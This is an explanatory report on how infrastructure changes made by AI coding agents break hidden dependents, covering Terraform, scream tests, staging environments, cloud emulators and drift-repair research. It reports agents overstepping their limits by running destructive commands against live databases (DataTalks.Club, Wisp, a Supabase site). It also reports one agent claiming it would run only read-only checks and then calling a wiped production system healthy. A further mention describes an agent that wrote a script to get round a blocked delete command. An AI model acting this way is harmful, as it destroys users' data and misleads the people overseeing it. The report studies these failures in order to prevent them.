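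When a change replaces a value with one that isn't known until afterwards, it causes trouble if an outsider has recorded the old value. For example, a payment company might accept connections only from the shop's current server address. If Terraform replaces the server, the plan shows the new address as "known after apply". The plan doesn't include the payment company, whose list of permitted addresses isn't in any system the shop can read.

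Engineers sometimes make a plan less complete to save time. Each query during the refresh takes hundreds of milliseconds. At 0.3 seconds each, querying 2,000 resources one at a time would take ten minutes, or one minute if Terraform queried ten at once and the provider allowed it. HashiCorp notes that larger users often skip the refresh or limit the plan to chosen resources. Without a refresh, Terraform treats its stored copy as accurate, so the plan would not show the database's extra memory.

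### DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran a Terraform command that destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and took the blame.

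Grigorev was setting up a second website. Claude advised him to give it a separate Terraform project, but he added it to the one that ran the course platform so that both could share a private network, saving perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed laptops and assumed that the state file was in shared online storage, but it was on his old computer.

The new laptop therefore had an empty state file. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's permission checks, so it was already creating them while he wondered why there were so many. He stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool.

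Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates, and he let it proceed.

| State file in the folder | What it contained | What an ordinary plan would do | What `terraform destroy` would do |
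|---|---|---|---|
| New laptop, at first | Nothing | Create about 100 resources | Nothing |
| After he stopped the agent | The duplicates created so far | Create the rest | Delete the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | Create the new website's five or six resources | Delete the course platform |

The figure of a hundred resources in the first row comes from Grigorev. He doesn't reproduce the later plans, so the other results are inferred from Terraform's rules. The last state file could be misleading because an ordinary plan would finally have looked normal, with the five or six new resources he had expected from the start. With the same file, however, `terraform destroy` became a command to delete the live platform. It would probably have left any remaining duplicates running, because the old state file didn't list them.

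The platform was lost because the agent replaced the empty Terraform state file and then ran a command whose effect depended on that file. Fortune (2026) gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake began the confusion, but Terraform had nothing to destroy while the state file was empty.

A plan would probably have prevented the loss. `terraform destroy` normally lists everything it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The list would have included the live database, the private network and the load balancers. Anyone who read it, including the agent, could have seen that these weren't duplicates.

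Most of this damage came from a wrong target, by the test used earlier. The agent meant to delete the duplicates, and a list of everything that depended on them would not have led it to the course platform. But the backups were a hidden dependency. Grigorev knew that AWS made nightly backups, but didn't know that deleting the database would delete them too. A plan would have helped less with the backups. Terraform's entry for an AWS database has a setting, on by default, that deletes the automated backups along with the database, so the warning would have been one line among dozens.

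To get a quick response from AWS, Grigorev moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. While he waited, he rebuilt much of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform. His Terraform configuration described the network and the load balancers in enough detail to recreate them, but it didn't contain the students' homework. AWS's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account, and about 24 hours after the deletion they restored it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

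His two accounts differ slightly. In the first, the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he said the agent asked and he agreed. He is the only witness to what the agent did.

### Blocking a deletion

Afterwards, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, kept copies of the database outside Terraform, and protected the database from deletion in two places. One is Terraform's `prevent_destroy` rule. HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* shows that with this rule set, `terraform destroy` stops with an error that names the protected resource. The rule would have stopped the command in February.

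However, the rule is part of the resource's entry in the description, and Terraform doesn't copy it to the state file. If an agent removes the whole entry while tidying the description, it removes the protection too. HashiCorp warns that Terraform then destroys the resource, because it is in the state file but no longer in the description. An agent could also remove the rule on purpose, since the error message lists disabling it as one way to continue.

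AWS's own deletion protection applies to any request to delete the database, whether it comes from Terraform, the command line or the website, so it doesn't depend on the description. Somebody with enough permissions can still switch it off, but that takes a separate step. In the interview, Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that wasn't allowed to run a delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He concludes that an agent shouldn't have any access to the live system, although he kept both of his own projects in one AWS account because separating them seemed too much work for one person.

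CloudFormation can show some of what uses a resource, which deletion protection doesn't do. It manages resources in groups called *stacks*. One stack can *export* a value, such as a security group's identifier, and other stacks can import it by name. CloudFormation can list the stacks that import the value, and it blocks anyone from changing or removing the value while any stack imports it.

If the shop had exported its group's identifier and the finance team's job had been in a stack that imported it, the agent's rename would have failed with an error, and the agent could have looked up who was using the group. The lookup doesn't require access to the other team's repository, so it can reveal dependents the agent couldn't otherwise find. But exports work only within one AWS account and region, and they cover only teams that import the value, so the agent could still have broken a script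 with the identifier typed in. Terraform lets one configuration read another's published values, but it doesn't track which configurations do so or block changes that would break them.

### Can agents find and repair drift?

Two recent systems use AI agents to deal with drift. One is meant to detect drift even when the agent's tools return wrong information, and the other updates the description to include changes people made by hand.

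*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. One reads the description and picks a property to verify, such as whether a server is reachable. The other writes and runs a command to check it, then records the result. The first agent may draw a conclusion only after two different checks of the same property. For example, if a logging tool returns nothing, the second agent might read the log files directly on the machine.

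The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of tasks from Microsoft Research in which an agent must detect, locate or explain a fault in a small cloud system. They ran each task five times with the model gpt-oss-120b. With working tools, RIVA succeeded in 43.8% of runs, compared with 28.0% for an ordinary single agent. When either the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance figures returned an empty answer without an error, RIVA averaged 50.0% and the single agent 27.3%.

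These figures don't show that RIVA overcomes faulty tools, since the faults hardly affected the single agent's average and RIVA did better with faulty tools than with working ones. The extra check does seem to help. When the researchers required only one check, the two agents did no better than the single agent, with 27.7% success on working tools. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that most of the gain came from dividing the work between two agents. Requiring three checks reduced success to zero, because AIOpsLab didn't offer enough different ways to check the same thing.

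The tasks are also a poor test of drift detection because they involve finding the cause of a fault, and drift often causes no fault until somebody applies an old description of the infrastructure. Abuzakuk and colleagues themselves consider the benchmark too restrictive and want one closer to real infrastructure as code.

The other system, NSync, built by Yang and colleagues, relies on the fact that every change to a cloud system becomes a request to the provider, whether somebody makes it with Terraform, on the website or from a script. NSync reads these requests from CloudTrail and discards those that only look something up. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. NSync then removes changes that cancel each other out, and an agent edits the Terraform description to match the remaining changes. The agent can check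 its edits with a shortened plan that lists only the resources that still differ.

To test NSync, the researchers introduced 372 cases of drift into five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. Most of the changes came from AWS's own instructions for routine maintenance. An answer counted as correct if a Terraform plan then showed no remaining difference from the real infrastructure, apart from resources that Terraform had yet to take over. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

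| | One attempt | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The 80% figure is the better guide to practice. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when one of three attempts had succeeded, but an operator who gets three different edits has to work out which to trust. The researchers also assumed that every outside change should stay. In a real system, some are mistakes or temporary fixes that somebody forgot to reverse, and NSync doesn't distinguish these from changes that should stay. The test covers only Terraform on AWS, and several of the researchers work for AWS.

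The ordinary agent's mistakes suggest that giving agents raw plans is risky. The full `terraform plan` output it read was long and presented every outside change as something to reverse. In some runs, the agent concluded that it could fix the drift by applying the old description, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to preserve. On one of the projects, removing the shortened plan from NSync lowered its success rate within three attempts from 98% to 60%.

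Terraform's feedback is more useful when an agent is writing code for infrastructure that doesn't exist yet. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that writes Terraform code and corrects it using errors from planning and applying it in a sandbox, partly on a cloud emulator. The agents scored 74.0 on a benchmark of such tasks with this feedback and 56.9 without it. The benchmark measures whether the agents produce the right infrastructure, so it can't show whether their changes would harm anything already running.

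NSync can add a forgotten server to the description, so later plans will include it. It wouldn't add the temporary server from the finance team's nightly job. CloudTrail records that job every time it runs, but NSync is designed to filter out resources that someone creates and then deletes.

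## Can switching something off briefly reveal who depends on it?

In a *scream test*, administrators switch something off in a way they can reverse, then wait to hear from whoever was using it. Before renaming the shop's security group, the agent could have run one by removing the old group's firewall rules for one night and keeping a copy. The finance team's job would have failed at 2 a.m., somebody would probably have complained in the morning, and the agent could have put the rules back.

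A scream test needs no map of dependencies and no access to other people's repositories. It can even reveal a dependent nobody recorded, such as the accountant, because she will notice that her exported file is missing. But her work stops until someone restores the export.

### Microsoft's unclaimed servers

Microsoft ran scream tests on a large scale in the mid-2010s, while it was moving its own systems to its Azure cloud. Its records often didn't show who owned a server, and asking didn't help much. According to Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015), owners typically answered that they needed their servers, and some of them were simply hoarding. The team instead picked servers with little activity and made them gradually less usable, in four stages of about a week each:

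1. A window at login asks the user to contact the IT department.
2. The server restarts every four hours.
3. All the server's services stop.
4. The team asks for permission to decommission the server.

Staff could start or reverse a stage by dragging a server from one group to another in the management software. In seven months they put 15,000 servers through the process and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. The wider programme decommissioned 7,000 servers and moved more than 6,000 to Azure.

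A 98% response rate is impressive when the ownership records are poor, but it counts replies from owners, who may not know about every dependent. An owner could agree to give up a server that another team needs for its yearly report. For the other 2%, about 300 servers, no owner replied in that time. Microsoft doesn't report how many decommissioned servers somebody later needed, and the case study also promotes Azure.

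Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025) reports that about 15% of machines were unused, more than the engineers had expected. Other mostly idle machines did useful work for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year. The company now considers it crude to switch machines off and see who complains. It relies instead on Azure's inventory, which makes ownership clearer, and reviews its machines every six months. A good inventory tells the team whom to ask about a machine, but that person may not know everyone who depends on it.

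### From warning to removal

Operators of services with many users usually take a slower route called *deprecation*, in which they announce that they will remove something and move its users elsewhere. In a staged deprecation, after the announcement, they warn anyone who still uses the old service, interrupt it briefly, then for longer, and finally remove it. Each short interruption is called a *brownout*.

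Google's book *Software Engineering at Google* reports that, in the company's experience, warnings alone slightly reduce the number of new uses but rarely get existing users to move. Warnings also pile up, because if package A uses B and B uses C, a warning from C appears whenever somebody builds A, even if that person can't change how B works. A deadline helps only if the team is allowed to break the programs of those who ignore it. Even then, the last remaining user may be a system the whole company needs, and nobody will dare to break it.

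Some teams at Google don't know that they rely on an old system that is due for removal. Searching the company's shared code repository usually finds the programs that use an old library. To find links between running systems, teams often announce planned outages that grow longer over the weeks and months before removal. A team that loses its service in one of these outages still has time to adapt or to ask for a later date. Google's engineers also sometimes rename a function meant only for internal use to see whose programs break. The book reports that planned outages often reveal unknown dependencies, but gives no counts.

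GitHub's removal of some old security methods is a well-documented public case. In September 2021, GitHub (2021) announced that it would stop accepting certain keys and encryption methods, along with the unencrypted Git protocol (`git://` addresses). It planned several short brownouts on 2 November and a longer one on 11 January 2022, then made the removal permanent in March (GitHub, *Removed unencrypted Git protocol and certain SSH keys*, 2022).

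Looker (2022), a data-analysis platform, told customers that the January brownout had broken some of their connections to GitHub for the day, and promised a way to generate new keys before the final date. GitHub had published its schedule four months before the brownout. Looker may have known about the deadline, but it evidently hadn't finished preparing, and it now had nine weeks left.

Brownouts can also reveal users whom a search would miss. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, found around 900 projects with `git://` addresses and changed them itself. Its *Deprecation of the git:// protocol on GitHub* warned that more of these addresses could be in a project's dependencies or *submodules*, other repositories that the project includes by address. One user had already run into this during the November brownout. In a GitHub discussion that Lightrun reposted, he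 wrote that his installations had failed although his own addresses used encryption. They failed while the installer was fetching submodules, so one of the submodules probably still had an old address.

### Outages of a service that is staying

Google also switches off Chubby, a service it has no plan to remove. Chubby is a *lock service*, which programs on many machines use to agree on things such as which of them is in charge. It failed so rarely that engineers began building services that couldn't work without it. When Chubby did go down, those services went down too, and the public noticed.

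The engineers responded by deliberately taking Chubby offline in any quarter when real failures haven't already brought its availability down to its target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that people come to rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the operator has promised.

Quarterly outages expose new dependencies while the people who added them still remember doing so and little else relies on them. A scream test just before removal may uncover ten years of dependencies at once. Regular outages also help because a single test's result is out of date as soon as somebody starts using the service again. Google uses automatic checks to block new uses during a deprecation for the same reason.

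### How long does a test have to last?

Suppose a job runs every T days and needs a certain server only for a moment. Somebody switches the server off for d days, starting at a random time. The test catches the job if it starts within the d days before a run. When d is less than T, the probability of this is

P = d / T

A one-day test therefore catches a monthly job with probability 1/30, about 3%, and a yearly job with probability 1/365, about 0.3%.

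| Length of test | Weekly job | Monthly job | Quarterly job | Yearly job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 14 days | 100% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| 28 days | 100% | 93% | 31% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 99% | 25% |

Operators leave systems off for widely varying lengths of time. Manifestly's *Server Decommissioning Checklist*, a template for administrators, recommends leaving a server off for at least 14 days, with the expectation that a quarterly job will fail in that time. By the formula, the chance of that is only 15%. The system administrator Ken Hess describes a process of two weeks off the network followed by two weeks without power. A Sun Microsystems director quoted in eWeek advised switching off mystery servers and waiting about 90 days, which would still miss three out of four yearly jobs.

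Planned outages like Chubby's are much shorter. *Service Level Objectives* doesn't give Chubby's target, but most Google services aim to be available 99.99% of the time, according to *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers. That allows about 53 minutes of failure a year, or 13 a quarter. A 13-minute outage would reveal a program that uses the service constantly, but it would have only about a 0.9% chance (13/1,440) of catching a nightly job that makes one brief call.

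If nobody complains, the test may have taught the operator very little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a quarterly job needs a certain server, and nothing else could. After a silent 14-day test, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%.

The same silence would rule out a daily job, provided that its failure would be noticed.

Choosing the right date can help more than lengthening the test. A one-day shutdown on the last day of the quarter catches every job that runs that day, including the quarterly ones, but that is also when an interruption would most disrupt the finance team. An operator could instead schedule the test during a rehearsal of the quarterly close, if the company holds one.

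An access log that goes back d days is as likely to contain the job as a d-day shutdown is to interrupt it, and reading the log interrupts nobody, so it makes sense to read it first. A shutdown can then show whether anybody really needs the data, and often who. It can also settle the fourth step of expand-and-contract, if the database's owner withdraws permission to read the old column for a while before dropping it.

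### When nobody complains

Even a long test fails to reveal a program that keeps working without the service it depends on. *The Calculus of Service Availability* recommends designing programs this way. A program might keep a stored copy of the data it needs, or offer a reduced service until the outage ends. These measures protect users, but they also hide the dependency. Suppose the shop's checkout uses the last known exchange rates for up to seven days when the rates service doesn't answer. A five-day test would produce no complaints, but if the owner then removed the rates service for good, the checkout would stop working a week later.

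Some programs *fail open*, meaning they let requests through when a check doesn't work. If an operator switches off a fraud detector and the shop accepts every order in the meantime, no customer will complain. A program may also need a service only when it starts, so a brief shutdown won't reveal that dependency unless the program restarts during it.

Disaster-recovery systems are idle by design, so switching one off briefly will probably not reveal what depends on it. If a main database fails once every three years, a random 30-day shutdown of its standby has about a 2.7% chance of coinciding with a failure. If it did, both databases would be down. Microsoft exempted disaster-recovery servers and inactive members of server clusters from its usage rules. To learn whether a standby works, engineers have to switch off the main system and see whether the standby takes over.

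A complaint is useful only if it reaches somebody who can connect it to the test. During its January brownout, GitHub put the explanation in the error message. When Walker (2022, *Github changes*) tried to download the mathematics software Sage that day, the command failed at once with a link to GitHub's announcement, and he concluded that he probably just had to replace `git:` with `https:`. If an administrator instead unplugs a server from the network, its users may see only a connection that times out, and they could spend hours looking for a fault in their own programs without ever contacting the administrator.

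A scream test is reversible only if the operator can switch the service back on and recover whatever its dependents missed. If an outside marketplace sends orders to a server during the shutdown and doesn't resend them, those orders are lost. When the service returns, all its dependents may also reconnect at once and overload it, much as restarting copies of Service Control overloaded their database at Google.

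In some settings even a brief interruption is unacceptable. *The Calculus of Service Availability* argues that users can't tell 99.99% availability from 100%, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and antilock brakes. The same reasoning rules out a scream test on a server that might carry a hospital's alarms or route emergency calls, because a patient could be injured before anyone discovers the dependency.

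The operator has to judge how much harm a test shutdown could do before knowing who depends on the system. Announcing the test, starting with a few minutes during working hours, and asking what kind of organisation uses the system all reduce the risk. Switching off an old build server at a software company will probably lead to nothing worse than a few angry messages. If the operator can't rule out a medical or emergency use, it is safer to keep the system running until someone has traced its users another way.

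### What would an agent need?

Deleting something still in use may also prompt complaints that reveal who depends on it, but by then the agent can't restore what it deleted, and its session has often ended. To test for dependencies properly, the agent would need permission to interrupt the service, a way to continue after the session ends, and a channel through which complaints reach it.

On a single user's machine, this is fairly easy. An agent tidying a home directory could rename an old settings folder, record the date, and leave the deletion to a session three months later. If a program malfunctions before then, the user can restore the old name. The program may have created a new folder with default settings, so the user has to check for that first.

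On a shared system, a request to clean up unused servers doesn't imply permission to interrupt them. Somebody who knows the business should approve the test dates, because an agent may not know that payroll runs on Thursday. Something other than the agent should also be able to end the test, such as a timer outside its session that restores the service even if the agent has stopped. Network engineers set a similar timer before changing a firewall.

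Complaints are a harder problem. People complain to a help desk or a colleague, and "my Monday report is blank" doesn't mention a security group. An agent could be good at this part of the work if it can read the help desk's tickets, since comparing hundreds of them with the times of a shutdown is tedious for a person. Several short tests make the comparison more reliable than one long test. Suppose a report fails on 5% of days for unrelated reasons. It would fail on the day of a single test by coincidence 5% of the time, but on all of three separate test days only

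0.05³ = 0.000125, or about once in 8,000 times,

if the failures are independent.

Agents could also start far more tests than an organisation can tolerate. Google found that teams and their users can handle only so much deprecation work at once, and compares exceeding that limit to closing every road in a city for paving on the same day. Overlapping tests would also make it unclear which shutdown had caused a complaint.

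Thread has published a procedure for retiring servers that reads like instructions for an AI agent and includes some of the necessary precautions. The agent must check for recent activity and, if anyone still uses the server, stop until somebody has looked into it. If no monitoring tool covers the environment, the agent must describe its dependency check as partial. Before any destructive step, it needs explicit approval of a plan that lists what has to move first. Checking recent activity will usually miss a quarterly job, but the agent could use the same approval request to propose a reversible shutdown, including its dates, the people to notify and when the server will be turned back on.

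## How well does a rehearsal in a staging or preview environment predict production?

A scream test interrupts real people, so engineers usually try a risky change on a copy first. Many teams keep a *staging environment*, a lasting copy of the live system, for this. Before an agent renames a column in the online shop's database, it can rename the same column in staging, run the tests there and read the error logs. If something breaks, customers aren't affected. But a rehearsal can reveal a broken dependent only if the copy contains that dependent and it runs during the rehearsal.

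### Ways to rehearse a change

Several teams usually share one staging environment. If the shop's checkout fails there after the agent's change, the cause may be another team's half-finished work. A *preview environment* avoids this problem because a hosting platform creates it for a single change and discards it afterwards. But previews don't last long. Prisma (2026) reclaims preview environments on its hosting service after 48 idle hours unless the user pins them, so a monthly job would rarely run in one.

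Copying a large database for every preview would be slow, so some database services offer *branches* made by *copy-on-write*. A new branch shares the original's stored blocks, and when a block changes on either side, the system stores the new version for that side only. A branch of the shop's 500 GB database is ready within seconds, and a migration that rewrites a 5 GB table adds about 5 GB of storage. The agent can also test the migration on real rows. If it makes the phone number required and 3,000 old customers have none, the migration fails on the branch, whereas it would probably succeed on a test database with ten invented customers.

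No customers use a branch, but engineers can imitate them by recording the requests that reach production, *replaying* them to a copy with the change, and comparing its responses with the old ones. They can also record the answers of outside services and play them back to the system under test, as *Enhanced Playback of Automated Service Emulation Models Using Entropy Analysis* (2016) describes. Replay works best for requests that only read data. If a recorded customer places an order, receives the number 5001 and then looks up order 5001, the copy may give the same order the number 8112, and the replayed lookup fails even though the change is fine.

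A *cloud emulator* is a program that imitates a cloud provider's services, usually on the developer's own machine. The developer changes a connection address so that the software under test calls the emulator instead of the provider. In Cloud Native Now's *The Sandbox Solution*, the chief executive of LocalStack, which makes an AWS emulator, argues that agents need such sandboxes because tests on real cloud resources are slow and expensive.

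### Where copies differ from production

| Part | Typical difference in a copy | What a rehearsal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Few rows, or rows with personal details replaced | Old rows that break a new rule |
| Traffic | Only the requests that the tests make | A page that no test opens |
| Configuration and secrets | Other passwords, addresses and limits | A setting that production lacks |
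| Outside services | Test accounts or recorded answers | A payment company that accepts only the old server's address |
| Scheduled jobs | Switched off, or due after the copy is gone | The month-end report |
| Scale | A few small servers | A migration that blocks a huge table for 20 minutes |
| Other teams' consumers | Mostly absent | The finance team's dashboard |

Engineers can improve most of these parts if they are willing to pay for it. They can use a database branch to get real data and replay recorded traffic to get realistic requests. A copy has an advantage over production for testing scheduled jobs, because an agent can run a month-end report on demand without sending it to anyone.

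Scale is harder to reproduce. Amazon's storage service S3 averages over 200 million requests per second, according to *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services*, by Jaber, Jin and colleagues. Its engineers use reference models, programs that specify how the service should respond, to help test changes. Small copies also differ from production in their timing. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) compares two versions of a banking system on an emulated AWS. All network traffic stayed within the machine, and the emulator reproduced neither AWS's delays nor its limits on request rates. The comparison also covers only the behaviour that the tests exercised, a limitation stated in the paper.

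### The dependents nobody copied

Other teams' dependent software is the part most often missing from a staging environment, because whoever builds the environment can include only the dependents they know about. An engineer who has never heard of the finance team's dashboard won't set up a copy of it in staging.

Suppose a column has 20 dependents in production. Twelve of them exist in the copy, and the tests exercise nine. The rehearsal can then expose breakage in at most

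9 / 20 = 0.45, or 45%,

of the dependents. The real share is probably lower, since a test may run a report without checking its figures.

A rehearsal that finds some of the faults can give false confidence, because a reviewer has good reason to trust a test that has just caught a real fault. Suppose the change breaks four of the 20 dependents, chosen at random. There is about a 93% chance that at least one of them is among the nine visible in the rehearsal, so the agent will probably see a failure. It repairs what it sees, repeats the rehearsal and gets a clean result. On average, only 1.8 of the four broken dependents were visible, and the other 2.2 will fail in production.

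Writing more tests could raise the count from nine to twelve. The other eight are harder to add. Some belong to teams that would have to set up their own copies, and some are people, such as the accountant, who won't copy her quarterly figures from a file that staging exports.

If engineers duplicate a machine instead of rebuilding it from a description, the copy can contain dependents nobody knows about. A duplicate of a server's disk includes its cron table and any forgotten scripts, and a database branch includes the views and triggers stored in the database.

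Replaying recorded production traffic against the old and new versions of a service can help too, because the recording includes requests from unknown callers. If a finance script requests an amount from the shop's order service, the old version may return 4500 and the new one 45. Comparing the responses would expose the change from cents to dollars, but it wouldn't show whether the script can handle it. Like a query log, a short recording will usually miss a quarterly job.

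These limits apply to a service that Prisma is planning. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the company's blog, that the service will duplicate a customer's production database, apply a migration to the duplicate and show "with certainty" whether the migration is safe to deploy. If the agent changed the shop's prices from cents to dollars, this check would presumably report success, because every command would run without an error. The duplicate wouldn't include the revenue report that divides by 100, which is outside the database. The check can establish that a migration runs on real data, which is useful, but not that the migration is safe for every program that reads the data.

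Because only production has all the dependents, some teams skip staging or use it sparingly, and rely on staged rollouts in production instead. This saves them the work of keeping a copy up to date, but the first failure affects a real user. An agent can reasonably test a new button this way, because a feature flag can turn it off again. Staged rollouts don't suit dropping a database column, because the column disappears simultaneously for every program that reads it.

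### How accurate are cloud emulators?

*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, compared real cloud services with two emulators, LocalStack and Azurite (Microsoft's emulator for Azure storage), by sending them the same calls and checking the responses and stored data. Of 255 operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in at least one case, including 37 that the emulators' makers considered fully supported. The emulators often accepted requests that lacked the necessary authorisation, so a rehearsal on one may not reveal that the agent's production credentials lack permissions it needs.

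The researchers also ran the tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulator and the real cloud. Of the 893 tests that used cloud services, 100 gave different results, and 96 of these passed on the emulator but failed on the real cloud. One project, DurableTask, accounted for 79 of the 100. One of its tests deletes a storage container and creates it again under the same name. The test passes on the Azurite emulator, which deletes the container immediately, but Azure deletes it in the background and rejects the new container until the deletion has finished.

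The split of 96 to 4 probably overstates how lenient emulators are. Nine of the ten projects run their routine tests on emulators, so their developers would already have dealt with most tests that fail there. When the researchers generated calls automatically, they found 35 discrepancies that could let faulty code through and 45 that would cause false alarms.

An emulator can hide a dependency by allowing an operation that the real service would refuse. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, describe an emulator that lets a user delete a virtual network while an internet gateway is still attached to it. AWS refuses the same request with a "DependencyViolation" error. An agent that rehearsed the deletion on the emulator would not learn that the attached gateway prevents it. In production, AWS would block the deletion, but a script with several steps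 could stop partway through. Bhatnagar and colleagues also found that the emulator covers 236 of the 731 AWS operations (32%) in the services they sampled. They have an interest in showing the weaknesses of handwritten emulators, because they propose generating emulators with language models instead.

Testing on the real cloud can be cheap. One project in the study by Mazhar and colleagues has 189 tests that make more than 120,000 calls to Azure's storage services. Running the full set 500 times cost $74.50, about 15 cents per run. An agent could rehearse on an emulator while it works, then run such tests once on the real service before it finishes. Servers and databases cost more and take longer to start.

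### Deploying into an empty account

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested infrastructure code written by language models on real AWS. Their benchmark has 153 tasks, and a solution counts as deployable if AWS can create everything it describes. This is much stricter than a syntax check, since 42.7% of the solutions with correct syntax failed to deploy. Six models succeeded on 20.8% to 30.2% of the tasks on the first attempt. With error messages and a human engineer's advice, all six passed 90% within 25 attempts. The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so current ones would probably need fewer attempts.

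Successful deployment was weak evidence that the code was right. In a sample of 51 tasks, an average of only 25.2% of the final solutions had all the resources and settings the user needed.

The researchers ran the benchmark in an empty AWS account and cleared it after every test so that one test couldn't affect the next. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the results are no evidence about effects on neighbouring systems, because the account contained none that could break. While building the benchmark, the researchers also repaired templates that had failed to deploy because they relied on other stacks.

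Testing in an empty account may even reward models for creating resources when they should use existing ones. The most common error, at nearly 15%, was to require the identifier of a resource such as a network without supplying one. The researchers think the models treated these resources as if they already existed. Creating them fixed the error in the empty account, but a company with a shared network would often have them already, and a server on a new network might be unable to reach the systems it needs.

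### When the rehearsal reaches production

A rehearsal can damage the live system if the two are still connected. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it deleted the live database. In July 2026, another agent destroyed a live database by using it as scratch space.

Before version 8, Prisma planned schema changes by replaying all of a project's earlier migrations in a disposable *shadow database* to work out the expected schema. According to Madden, Prisma wiped this database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually created the shadow database itself, but hosting providers often didn't allow that, so the user had to supply the address of one. Prisma's documentation warns against giving the address of the real database.

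The developer of a personal website had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase, and allowed it to run commands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the case to 28 July, quotes the start of the Reddit post in which the developer complained that the agent wiped the whole database within ten minutes. According to the more detailed retelling in Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema, with the live database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` setting. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began rebuilding its tables from the project's migration files.

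All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could recover or rebuild most of the content from backups and other sources. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer that it was to blame.

Two of the tables, for blog posts and access keys, didn't come back even in empty form, because the outdated migration files omitted them. So even a properly separate shadow database would have been incomplete, and a program that read blog posts would have had no blog posts table to read.

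The agent acted on the wrong target. A list of what relied on a disposable database wouldn't have shown the agent that the address belonged to the live one. The developer is the only source for these details, and Antipov doesn't explain why the agent used that address.

The same command had already destroyed the live database of Wisp, a company that makes blogging software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July, is better evidence than a Reddit post because the company found the agent's session record. The agent had given the live address twice, once as the database to inspect and once as the shadow database. The database password had come from a settings file left in a temporary worktree. Just before running the command, the agent had written that it would run only read-only checks, and afterwards it reported that production was healthy. Seventy-two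 seconds after the command, a returning user was given a new account.

Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* adds that the team had come to trust the agent because it had worked well in staging. But staging can hide this kind of mistake. If an agent empties a staging database that developers regularly refill, they may not notice the loss and may count the rehearsal as a success.

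People make the same mistake. A user on Answer Overflow had a database of about 800,000 records, and an AI agent had changed its schema so that it no longer matched the migrations. While trying to fix this, the user followed a prompt to configure a shadow database, changed the connection address and soon found that all the tables were gone.

Prisma 8 removes this trap by comparing recorded versions of the schema without connecting to any database. A more general safeguard is to run the rehearsal with passwords that work only on the copy and to block its network connections to production, so that a wrong address produces an error. Before starting the rehearsal, an agent can test the block by trying to connect to production, and continue only if the attempt fails.

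Isolating the copy makes it less realistic, because it can't call the payment company or the finance team's service. But without isolation, a more exact copy is more dangerous. A branch of the shop's database contains real customers' email addresses, and a duplicate of the server's disk may contain the job that sends them invoices. Engineers can't switch off jobs they don't know about, so they have to block every outgoing connection and allow only those they have checked.

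If the duplicate server tries to send a file to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m., the firewall will block and log the attempt, and somebody can find out who receives that file from the real server every night.

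## Do agents break less when they are given dependency maps, previews and undo?

Researchers can test whether maps, previews and undo reduce the damage agents do by giving agents the same tasks with and without this help. Evaluations of two 2026 systems come close to such a test. One system gives agents a map from code to tests, and the other shows them which files each command changed. Researchers also tested undo in a 2025 system for agents that repair cloud services. A third 2026 system checks cloud operations before they run, but its published evaluation doesn't involve agents.

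### A map from code to tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that works out which tests a change to a Python project might break, so that the agent can run them before submitting the change. The tool reads the project's code without running it and builds a dependency graph, which records which file contains a function, which function calls another, which file imports another, which class extends another, and which test exercises which code. Tests rarely declare what they test, so the tool links them to code mostly by file name, assuming for example that `test_foo.py` tests `foo.py`. If several files match, it picks the one in the nearest folder.

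When an agent has changed some files, the tool looks for tests linked to them and gives each test a score:

score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c

where w is a weight for the type of link and c is the tool's confidence in it.

| Link between the test and the changed code | w | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
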